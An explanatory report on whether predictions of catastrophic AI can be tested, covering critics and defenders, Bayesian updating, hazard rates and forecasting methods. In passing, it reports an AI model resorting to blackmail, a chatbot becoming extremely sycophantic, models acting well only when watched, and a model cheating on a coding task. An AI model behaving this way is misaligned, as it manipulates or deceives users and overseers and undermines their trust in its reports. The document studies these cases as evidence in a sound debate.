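# Whether the arrival of dangerous AI can be forecast, and whether evidence can test the prediction in advance

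## The objection and the ideas needed to judge it

Some AI researchers and philosophers predict that people will one day build an AI system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe, with human extinction as the usual example. This report calls such an AI a *dangerous system*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this warning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), before today's chatbots existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeated it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis.

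Some people who warn that dangerous AI will arrive give no date and name few signs that should appear first. They are making an *open-ended prediction*, which says that something will happen but sets no deadline. Critics object that no amount of waiting could contradict such a prediction, and that if it does come true, the confirmation will come too late to be useful. They argue that the prediction is not *falsifiable*, meaning that no possible observation could contradict it, and that it therefore deserves little confidence or no place in policy.

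In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) called the position of people who fear extinction from AI "non-scientific". He asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that AI was entering "a danger zone". He said the usual reply was that he could not prove the catastrophe wouldn't happen, and he objected that some campaigners based extreme demands on that reply. He said these demands ranged from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war.

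Matthew Barnett made a narrower complaint in 2024, in response to a statement of MIRI's strategy. He argued that a model of the world good enough to support near-certainty about extinction should also yield new predictions about the years before extinction, which other people could check. He found hardly any. Barnett has since co-founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading AI labs for training their models. In November 2025 he and his co-founders replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They ask for a theory with testable consequences for the systems that exist before one, and they call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable".

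These critics have a financial interest in AI. It is core to many of the start-ups in Andreessen's portfolio (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*), and Mechanize makes its money from AI development. This is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to reject it. Andreessen makes the same charge against people whose salaries depend on AI risk.

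### The argument in four premises

Put together from these versions, the objection runs as follows.

1. The prediction has no date.
2. It names no *intermediate observation*, meaning something that people could see before the predicted event and that bears on whether the event will happen.
3. Nobody can test a claim that has neither until it comes true.
4. A claim that nobody can test in advance deserves no high confidence and should not guide policy.

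Premises 1 and 2 are about what particular people have said, so they apply to only some predictions. The most publicized warnings of September 2026 do include dates. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, as writing that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the same company, put the probability of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. But humanity surviving the decade would not contradict Coxon's "could", and a forecast of a little over 10 percent for extinction still leaves a nearly 90 percent chance of survival. Adding a date answers premise 1 but may do little to answer premise 3.

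Forecasters can also move their dates. Internet of Bugs complains in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* that the predictors "just move the timeline" whenever they miss. One example it gives is the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, who have since said that their timelines are longer. This complaint is weak on its own, because a forecaster who sees slower progress than she expected should push her date back. It becomes a good complaint when she keeps moving the date without ever changing her confidence in the outcome.

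Read literally, Premise 2 is false of Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and colleagues themselves reproduce six lines of evidence from the book's online appendix, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic after an update. The two sides disagree about whether such incidents favor the theory at all.

*Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against stating the probability of an AI catastrophe as a number, has a better version of the premise. It separates proximate estimates from ultimate ones. For COVID, hospitalization rates and case severity were proximate, and the infection fatality rate was ultimate. Epidemiologists had models that connected the two, and they could test those models against actual deaths. AI safety researchers have plenty of proximate findings, such as whether a training method produces deceptive behavior,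 or whether a model that passes its safety evaluations acts differently once conditions change. But the essay argues that they have no tested model for getting from those findings to "15% chance of extinction". So the defender can name intermediate observations, but the critic can still ask how much each one should change anyone's estimate, and on whose authority.

Premises 3 and 4, by contrast, are general principles about evidence and belief, and would apply equally to predictions of earthquakes or the second coming. Judging them requires some probability theory, but it helps to know first what the objection is supposed to prove.

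### Four conclusions that critics draw

Some critics who start from roughly these premises conclude that the prediction is false, some that it is not science, some that its holders are too confident, and some that governments and funders cannot use it. A person can accept any one of these conclusions and deny the others, so each needs its own support.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues that one version of the prediction, which comes with a timeframe, is false. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers that they need not worry about Coxon's scenario, in which the human species might be gone in five years, though he insists that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. His objection assumes that there are already enough grounds to judge the claim, so he is not calling it untestable.

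The objection that the prediction isn't science is about how people hold and defend it. Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, with its long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that nobody has observed. Even if they are right, the prediction could still be true. Caesar either sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon or he didn't, and it is no less likely that he did just because nobody can test it.

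Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe vary so widely "because we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two of them. In one, nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. In the other, 89 people, some of them forecasters with better than average records and the rest other experts, put the chance of extinction by AI within this century at 0.38 percent. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain so large a gap. Véliz also thinks the lower figures are probably nearer the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that we are clueless. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 0.38 percent is very confident that it won't happen. If nobody has a clue, that counts against the low number as much as the high one.

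The Cosmos Institute essay is the clearest example of the last conclusion. It criticizes the figure as a tool, arguing that one which ranges from 0 to 99 percent depending on the speaker is about as useful as no figure. It adds that readers should not infer that AI risk is unworthy of attention. To conclude that we should do nothing, a critic would also need to say what would be lost by acting and what would be lost by waiting, and neither follows from whether the prediction can be tested.

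Barnett and colleagues draw all four conclusions in one essay, but two of them are in tension. They hold that the theory is untestable, and also that millions of ordinary conversations with well-behaved chatbots count against it. If the conversations count against it, the theory is at least slightly testable. Perhaps the fair reading is that the theory as most people would understand it does badly when tested, while Yudkowsky and Soares have adjusted the version they defend after each result. That is a serious accusation about the defenders' conduct, but it leaves open how probable the theory is.

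### The arrival claim and the harm claim

The prediction of catastrophe has two parts. The *arrival claim* is that people will at some point build a dangerous AI, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe. The *harm claim* is that such an AI, if built, probably would cause one.

Mechanize's founders accept something close to the arrival claim but reject the harm claim. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu says in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. According to the trade site Outsource Accelerator, Barnett expects full automation to take 10 to 20 years and his co-founders 20 to 30. This is not quite the arrival claim, since an AI that can do every job might conceivably still lack the means to do anything irreversible. In rejecting the harm claim, the founders draw a comparison with humans whom genetic engineers make smarter over many generations.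 The enhanced people would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but there would be many stages along the way at which to notice and correct problems.

Suppose that next year an AI system does all the engineering at a software firm for six months without human help. Everyone in this dispute should then raise their probability for the arrival claim. But nobody would have a reason to change their mind about the harm claim, because Barnett and Yudkowsky both expected AI to become that capable and disagree about what it will do once it is.

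The probability that a dangerous system arrives and causes a catastrophe is the probability of arrival multiplied by the probability of harm given arrival. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both put arrival at 50 percent, but the optimist puts harm given arrival at 10 percent and the pessimist at 90. Their totals are 5 and 45 percent. The news from the software firm moves both of them to 80 percent for arrival, which raises their totals to 8 and 72 percent. Both are right to see more danger, but the pessimist's total is still nine times the optimist's. Fast progress in AI can therefore raise everyone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe without vindicating the people who predicted one.

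Evidence about the harm claim has to come from other sources, such as experiments on whether AI systems pick up goals that their developers did not intend. Andreessen's main argument, that AI is not alive and so does not want anything, is also about harm. If correct, it would apply to a system of any ability, so we can't test it by measuring how fast abilities have grown.

### Probability as degree of belief

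In some settings a probability is a frequency. The Cosmos Institute essay's example of a good probability comes from John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could check him. Nobody can rerun the century to count how often AI catastrophe occurs, so a "10 percent" chance of it is instead a *degree of belief*, a measure of how strongly a person expects something given what she knows. The essay's objection is that the only rule for degrees of belief is consistency with one another, so a person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent and bear no relation to the world.

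There is something to this. But consistency asks for more than it seems to, because it governs how beliefs must change as well as how they fit together at one moment. The rule for change is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. When an observation comes in,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the observation is on one hypothesis than on its rival.

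Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone assigns a 20 percent probability to the hypothesis that present training methods leave AI systems with lasting goals their developers did not intend. Researchers are about to test whether a model behaves well only when it can tell that they are watching. She estimates a 60 percent chance that they will find this behavior if the hypothesis is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. If they find it, her odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises her probability from 20 percent to 33.3 percent.

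The chance that the sign doesn't appear is 40 percent if the hypothesis is true and 70 percent if it is false. The ratio of these chances is 4/7, so if the sign doesn't appear, her odds fall to 1 to 7 and her probability to 12.5 percent.

Before the test, she should expect to see the sign with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 36 percent, and to see nothing with probability 64 percent. The average of her two possible later beliefs, weighted by those chances, is 0.36 × 33.3 + 0.64 × 12.5, or 20 percent, which is the probability she started with. The *law of expected evidence* is that today's probability must always equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after looking, so if one result could raise a belief, another must be able to lower it.

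When Yudkowsky and Soares count an episode of blackmail as evidence for their theory, they accept that they would have to be less confident in it if testers had looked for such behavior and never found it. Likewise, critics who treat friendly chatbots as evidence of safety have to count unfriendly ones as evidence of danger.

The law doesn't require the two movements to be the same size, though, and many bad arguments come from assuming it does. We can see this by comparing the sign above with a much rarer one, again starting from 20 percent.

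| Sign | Chance if hypothesis true | Chance if false | Belief if sign appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 30% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Rare | 5% | 0.5% | 71.4% | 19.3% |

The absence of a rare sign is almost no evidence, even when its appearance would be strong evidence. A person can therefore honestly say "this would change my mind completely" and then barely change their mind when the sign fails to appear. This looks like a refusal to learn, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart in a single case. The difference shows over many trials, because the small changes of someone who is learning should add up.

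Premise 3 has two readings. If "test" means "contradict outright", then testing a claim requires an observation that could not happen if the claim were true, and very few claims about probabilities meet that standard. For example, a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time could produce any run of flips. Yet 60 heads in 100 flips favor the claim that the coin has this bias over the claim that it is fair by about 7.5 to 1, and 600 in 1,000 favor it by more than 500 million to 1. On the looser reading, a claim is testable if some observation has a likelihood ratio other than 1, so one good intermediate observation is enough to defeat the premise.

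Premise 4 has a gap. If a prediction is so vague that every observation is equally probable whether it is true or false, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds never change. Someone who believes the prediction can't claim that events have supported it, and anyone who does claim this is open to criticism, but the odds don't go down either. The belief keeps the probability it started with, and whether that probability should be high or low is a separate question. Barnett recognized this in 2024. He started low because new technologies have not so far wiped out any civilization, and he asked for predictions that could justify moving up from there. His own figure for the century was still something under 20 percent, so he was not dismissing the risk. A defender of the prediction would start higher because of theoretical arguments about what very capable systems would do, and the disagreement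 is then about those arguments.

Evidence cannot change a probability of exactly zero or 100 percent. The Cosmos Institute essay lists Yudkowsky at roughly 95 to 100 percent and Andreessen at zero. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by, so a person who really held that number could not learn otherwise from any experiment or disaster. If the essay reports him correctly, this applies to Andreessen, who asked what would falsify the hypothesis. A flat 100 percent is equally fixed, but 95 percent is not. At 95 percent the odds are 19 to 1, and it would take a lot of evidence, favoring the rival hypothesis by 19 to 1, to make the two equally likely.

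Bayes' rule takes the likelihoods in the two middle columns of the table as given, and the dispute over AI is mostly about those likelihoods. Two researchers can watch the same model cheat on the same coding task, apply the rule correctly, and revise their beliefs in opposite directions, because one expects such cheating from a system with alien goals and the other expects it from a system trained on human writing. The critics are right to ask for the likelihoods before the test, when nobody knows the result.

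## What a prediction without a date claims, and how the passing of time bears on it

The word *falsifiable* comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it to distinguish the statements of empirical science from all others. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) applied this standard to claims that something exists. "There are white ravens" names no place or time. One white raven would prove it, but no observation could contradict it, because nobody can search all of space and time. One white raven would refute "All ravens are black", but no number of black ones could prove it. Popper called both statements "unilaterally decidable" because observation can settle each of them in only one direction.

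The prediction that people will one day build a dangerous system has the same form as the claim about white ravens. Building such a system would prove the prediction and refute its denial, that people will never build one, but years without one can neither refute the prediction nor prove the denial. By Popper's criterion, the undated prediction is "metaphysical", his word for statements outside empirical science, while its denial is scientific.

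The critics are right that the prediction can't be falsified if it has no date. But as with Caesar's sneeze, that doesn't make it any less probable. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100 percent, so if being unfalsifiable made "dangerous AI will arrive" less probable, it would make "dangerous AI will never arrive" more probable without any evidence.

One of Popper's examples makes the criterion look stronger than this. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Karl Popper summoning demons*, he imagines a theory that some sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced in the right way at the right time and place, will make the Devil appear. Someone could verify this theory by hitting on the couplets, but nobody could refute it. The theory is absurd because we have no reason to expect it to be true, not because of its form. "There is an element with atomic number 72" has the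 same form, and the periodic table gave chemists good grounds for believing it. Popper himself discusses this element, hafnium. Attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, so that chemists knew what to look for. Popper later added a footnote saying that only an *isolated* existential statement is never falsifiable, and that one belonging to a wider theory can make the theory easier to test. It is therefore better to ask defenders of the arrival claim whether it belongs to such a theory than whether it is falsifiable on its own.

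### Why "eventually" implies a deadline

Adding a date makes it possible to show that the claim is false as well as that it is true. "People will build a dangerous system by 2066" will be clearly true or false in 2067, provided that people agree on what counts as a dangerous system. Many people who predict that dangerous AI will arrive refuse to give a date. But if they give their prediction a probability, they have committed themselves to something close to a date.

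Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent confident that a dangerous system will arrive but says she has no idea when. She still can't give every future year the same chance. Even at a hundredth of a percentage point per year, her total would pass 80 percent after 8,000 years. The chance she gives each year must eventually shrink, so there must be a date before which 79 of her 80 percentage points fall. She may not know that date, and it may be very far off. But if it passes and no dangerous system has appeared, only one point for arrival remains against 20 for "never", and she should put the probability of arrival below 5 percent.

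The effect is easier to see with a nearer deadline. Suppose she gives 80 percent to arrival within 40 years, thinks each of those years equally likely, and gives the other 20 percent to "never". This is like drawing one ticket from a hundred, two for each year and 20 marked "never", and keeping it hidden. Each year without an arrival rules out two tickets, and she divides her belief equally among the rest. After ten years without an arrival, 80 tickets remain, and 60 of them are for later years, so the chance that a dangerous system ever arrives is 60/80, or 75 percent. Two of the 80 are for the next year, so the chance of arrival in that year is 2.5 percent.

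| Years without an arrival | Tickets left | Chance it ever arrives | Chance it arrives next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 2% |
| 10 | 80 | 75% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 60 | 67% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 40 | 50% | 5% |
| 39 | 22 | 9% | 9% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Ten quiet years are certain if "never" is true, and 75 percent likely if a dangerous system is coming within the 40 years. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3/4, which lowers her odds of arrival from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1. Each quiet decade is evidence against the arrival claim, but the first lowers her confidence by only 5 percentage points, while the third lowers it by 17.

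What people find odd about the table is that its last two columns move in opposite directions. After 20 quiet years she should be less sure that a dangerous system will ever arrive and more worried that one will arrive next year. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied this pattern with a problem that happens to use the same numbers. You are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts letters in your desk 80 percent of the time, and the desk has eight drawers, all equally likely. As you open one empty drawer after another, your long-term hope (that the letter is in the desk at all) falls, while your short-term hope (that it is in the next drawer) rises. If *L* is the chance at the start that the letter is in the desk, *n* the number of drawers and *i* the number already searched, then

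long-term hope = *L*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*)

short-term hope = *L* / (*n* − *iL*)

With *L* = 0.8, *n* = 8 and *i* = 4, these come to 67 percent and 17 percent. Each drawer represents five years of the forecast, so four empty drawers represent 20 quiet years.

Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two problems each, some about the desk and some about waiting for a late bus that may have stopped running. No student who had to give numbers got them right, and only 12 of the 61 gave answers in which long-term hope fell and short-term hope rose. In about two-thirds of the answers, students held fixed a probability that should have changed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at its original 10 percent and subtracted that amount for each one searched, so their long-term hope fell too fast, to 40 percent after four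 drawers.

Both mistakes are easy to find in arguments about AI. A forecaster who is still at 80 percent after 20 quiet years makes the same mistake as the student with the desk. A critic who takes 20 quiet years as proof that next year is safer than ever assumes, as seven of the students did, that both kinds of hope must fall together. When the experimenters redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group of 54 got the numbers right. But none of the 54 then solved the bus problem, which has the same solution. Predicting the arrival of dangerous AI is also a waiting problem, so it is better to ask for the arithmetic than to trust anyone's intuition.

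How much a quiet decade should lower a forecaster's probability depends on how widely she spreads it over time. If she spreads the 80 percent evenly over 400 years instead of 40, ten quiet years lower it only to 79.6 percent. But she then gives only a 2 percent chance to arrival in the next ten years, where the shorter spread gave 20. If a quiet decade would barely change her forecast, she can't claim much danger in that decade. The complaint that open-ended predictions are too vague to refute seems strongest to me against someone who asks for urgent action as if her spread were 40 years, but answers every quiet decade as if it were 400.

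She also cannot treat the developers' persistence as a sign that success is coming. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses in each period which projects to fund, when at most one of them can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the researcher's best policy is to continue until it succeeds, and there is some chance that it never will. Decades of investment could therefore be rational and still produce nothing.

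### Constant and uncertain hazard rates

The *hazard rate* is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. In the ticket example it rises from 2 percent to 9 only because the forecaster is sure that a dangerous system will come within 40 years or not at all. As years pass without one, the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. If she held other beliefs, the same uneventful years would affect the hazard rate differently.

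Suppose she thinks instead that the hazard rate is 2 percent a year and always will be. Radioactive atoms behave this way, since an atom that has lasted a thousand years is no closer to decaying than a new one. Her forecast for the next year stays at 2 percent whether 20 or 200 years have passed without a dangerous system. She also thinks that such a system is certain to arrive eventually, and waiting doesn't change that either. The critics' complaint is true of this forecaster. But she would have to know the rate, and it is hard to see how she could. Physicists measure decay rates by watching enormous numbers of atoms, but we can observe only one civilization trying to build advanced AI.

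If she is unsure of the rate, she can again learn from waiting. Suppose she gives equal chances to a rate of 3.9 percent a year and a rate of 0.1 percent, which average 2 percent. Ten quiet years have a probability of about 67 percent at the high rate and 99 percent at the low one. After those ten years, the probability she gives the high rate falls from 50 percent to 40, and her forecast for the next year falls to 1.6 percent.

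| Years without an arrival | Even spread over 40 years | Constant rate | Mixture of two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 5% | 2% | 1.0% |

All three forecasters would today give a 2 percent chance for next year. After thirty years without a dangerous system, one would be more worried, one equally worried and one less. How waiting should change a forecast therefore depends on how the forecaster spreads her probability over all the years. In the mixture, the chance that a dangerous system ever arrives stays at 100 percent, because even the low rate makes arrival certain eventually. If she adds a third possibility, a rate of zero, that chance also falls with waiting.

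The mixture is probably the most natural of the three for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. The even spread requires a reason why arrival is possible in year 40 but impossible in year 41, and the constant rate requires knowledge that nobody has. But the mixture still requires some basis for choosing its starting rates.

### Setting a hazard rate from past failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed a way to estimate the probability that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) will arrive by a given date. The report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. AGI need not be dangerous, but the method would also work for dangerous AI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research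 began as a field, and has since heard only how much effort went into the research each year and that nobody has yet succeeded. He asks what that person should believe.

The simplest answer uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance from 0 to 100 percent is considered equally likely at the start. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2020, 64 years had counted as failures, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20 percent.

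Davidson rejects this calculation, because the same starting point implies a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within the first ten. Nobody who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have believed that in 1956. He keeps Laplace's method but lowers the chance on the first trial, choosing it by comparison with other difficult technologies that scientists have seriously tried to build. One of his central values is 1/300. With this value, and a standard setting for how fast failures count, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is

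1 / (300 + *n*)

After 64 failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures in a row is 363/379, or 95.8 percent, which leaves about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

In this calculation, 64 years of failure lowered the annual chance only from 0.33 percent to 0.27 percent. A few decades without success should not much discourage someone who expects a task to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low forecast. Anyone using his method who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. This answers critics who cite the field's long history of failure, but it also limits what the forecaster can claim, because the forecast depends heavily on the starting value. Starting values from 1/1,000 to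 1/100 give forecasts for 2036 from 1 to 9 percent.

The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. The central forecast for 2036 rises from 4 percent to 8 if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work that researchers have done, and to 15 if it is an increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so Davidson expected many more trials per year than in the past. Counted this way, a year of heavy investment without AGI is more evidence against the claim that it will arrive than a year without AGI in the 1970s. He then weighted several versions of the calculation, including a 10 percent weight on AGI being impossible, lowered the weights of those that past failure made less likely, and arrived at 8 percent overall.

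A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to the method, called the method "useless". He argued that AI research had no clear first trial, and that even if it had, that trial's chance of success would not be evidence about later trials. This seems right as a description of how research works. Davidson defends the method by arguing that the results depend on the inputs and not on the picture of repeated trials. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the current edition of his report, compares his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The chance of success in that model starts much lower, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, but after a few decades the two models agree to within a factor of two.

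More seriously, the method ignores all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, a limitation Davidson himself lists. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. A forecaster who thinks today's systems are close would think the forecasts too low. The method gives a starting point for people who know only that nobody has succeeded yet, but everyone in this dispute has more information.

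### Telling an honest change of date from an evasive one

Some evidence suggests that experts outside AI also move their dates after a miss, as Internet of Bugs accuses AI forecasters of doing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and compared how much they changed their minds with how much Bayes' rule required. According to CXO Advisory's summary of his book, "off on timing" was a standard defense among experts whose forecasts had failed. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that after a surprise, experts who drew on many ideas changed their minds by about 59 percent of the required amount. Those devoted to one big idea did so by only 19 percent, and some of them moved in the wrong direction.

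But an honest forecaster's date can move later even without news of slower progress. Suppose the forecaster with the tickets started in 2026 and gave arrival a 50 percent chance by 2051. If dangerous AI has not arrived by 2036, her 50 percent date becomes 2056, and if it has not arrived by 2046, the date becomes 2061. Her only new evidence is that it has not arrived, and she has followed Bayes' rule exactly, yet her date moves five years later every decade. With a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a year, the date is always about 34 years away, so it moves a full year later every year.

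To tell the two kinds of change apart, we need a record of what the forecaster previously said would count as an arrival and how she spread her probability over the years. Popper similarly thought scientific theories should be definite enough for everyone to recognize a new assumption as a revision. The definition of the event matters as much as the date. Internet of Bugs points out that Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence both as smarter than humanity collectively and as better than every human at almost every mental task. Those two things might arrive decades apart, so a forecaster who hasn't chosen between them can change what she means by superintelligence without changing her date.

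If a forecaster has recorded a probability for each year, the rule is to remove the probabilities for years that have passed and scale up the rest in proportion. The passing of time alone justifies only this change. To move the date further, she must name a reason that would have brought the date closer had it turned out the other way. A change is evasive if it restores confidence that waiting should have removed, or if it moves the date further without such a reason.

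Ines, an invented forecaster, says in 2026 that dangerous AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2066, spread evenly over the 40 years, and a 20 percent chance of never arriving. She adds that she is assuming steady growth in computing power. If the growth stops, she will stretch the remaining years by a third, and if it doubles, she will shorten them by a third. By 2036 no dangerous system has arrived and the growth has stopped. Because ten years have passed without an arrival, she lowers the chance that one ever arrives to 75 percent. She spreads that chance over the 40 years to 2076 instead of the 30 to 2066. Her forecast for the next year is now 1.9 percent, and the date by which she gives arrival a 50 percent chance has moved from 2051 to about 2063. Anyone could have worked out this large change in advance from what she wrote in 2026.

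In 2026, Walter gives 80 percent to dangerous AI arriving by 2066, spread evenly over the four decades, and 20 percent to "never". If it hasn't arrived by 2036, he should lower the 80 percent to 75. Instead, without giving a reason, he gives 80 percent to arrival by 2076, again spread evenly, and 20 percent to "never". He has now put 20 percent on the decade after 2066, to which he had originally given nothing. If he does the same every ten years, he will still be at 80 percent in 2066, when his original forecast leaves no chance of arrival.

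A single change to a forecast may be hard to judge, since people can usually think of a reason for it afterwards, but a series of changes is easier. Apart from the delay that uneventful years justify, new evidence should sometimes bring a forecaster's date closer. If it only ever pushes the date back, she could have predicted her own revisions, and by the law of expected evidence she should have made them already. Internet of Bugs cites the *AI 2027* team's lengthened timelines, but the lengthening alone doesn't show which kind of change the team made. That depends on what its members had said before and why they moved.

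Walter could reply that he has always believed in a constant hazard rate of about 4 percent a year, which makes the chance of arrival within the next 40 years 80 percent no matter when anyone asks. That view is coherent, but someone who held it in 2026 would have given a 4 percent chance to arrival in the next year and no chance to "never", whereas Walter gave 2 percent to the first and 20 percent to the second. Without a record of those two numbers, nobody could show that he had changed his forecast.

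## How well arrival dates for advanced AI have been forecast

Ines and Walter, the two invented forecasters, each gave dangerous AI a probability for every year. An argument of Popper's implies that nobody could have a scientific basis for such numbers. He made it in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the belief that history follows laws toward a fixed end. The blogger naimisha_forest sets out the steps in *Can we predict the future course of history?* The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, and so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends most on the second step, and the reason given for that step is that anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery would already have made it.

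Popper's argument seems to apply directly to advanced AI, which probably depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, but it only rules out knowing what those discoveries will be. The head of a patent office can forecast how many patents her staff will grant next year without describing any of the inventions. Popper accepted a similar limit, writing that people could still predict that certain developments will happen under certain conditions, and that he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.

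Popper's views on trends are more awkward for AI forecasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought astronomers can predict eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike human society. A law of physics holds everywhere, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He thought nobody could get an unconditional prediction from a trend, though he didn't deny that trends exist or are useful. If he is right, a forecaster should say "if spending and research keep growing as they have, AI will match human experts by 2035" rather than just "AI will match human experts by 2035". Ines did something like this when she stated her assumption about computing power.

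Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish progress by *grind*, meaning hard work and money, from progress by *insight*, meaning new ideas. People forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely extremely late. Insight is much harder to forecast. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what they want to prove. AI forecasters usually don't know which new insights AI needs, if any. Someone who forecasts AI as if it needed only grind therefore has to show that it needs no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skip this step.

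### Asking experts

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2047, and respondents to a later survey gave it the same chance by 2042. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50 percent date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind, since two wordings of nearly the same question drew answers 69 years apart.

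This method's weak point is its assumption that people who are good at building AI are also good at predicting when it will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala give reasons to doubt this. Experts judge best when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who forecasts human-level AI gets no feedback until it arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions, made from 1950 onwards and collected by researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Of the 62 made by experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 made by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Expert predictions were often 50 years apart. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the joke that experts always expect AI just in time to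 save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

This is good evidence that the experts had no special skill, but weaker evidence that today's dates are wrong. If people predict "20 years" in every decade, some of them will eventually be right even without skill. The prediction was wrong in 1970, but someone who made it in 2010 was predicting 2030, which many forecasters now find plausible.

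Most predictions in the collection also come from people who chose to publish a date, and such people may be unusually excited about AI. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) compares the collection with every survey that AI Impacts could find. In an early survey, which Donald Michie ran in the 1970s, most of the computer scientists apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, although forecasts of distant dates are also the least likely to be proved wrong early.

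### Comparing computers with brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate an arrival date instead of relying on opinion. She estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and from that how much it would take to train an AI with similar abilities and when somebody would be able to pay for it. Nobody knew how efficiently engineers could train such a system, so she used several starting points. The lowest was roughly what a brain computes while a child grows up, and the highest, more than a trillion times larger, was everything that animals' nervous systems have computed over evolution. Weighing them together, she arrived at a 50 percent chance of AI that transforms the economy by about 2050. Two years later she moved her own date to about 2040.

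Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised several objections to the method. One argued that natural selection depends only on how many offspring an animal has, so counting every computation in its brain is a strange way to measure how much "training" evolution did. Another compared the method to predicting fusion power from the date when factories could make the magnets. A third asked what data anyone would train such a system on.

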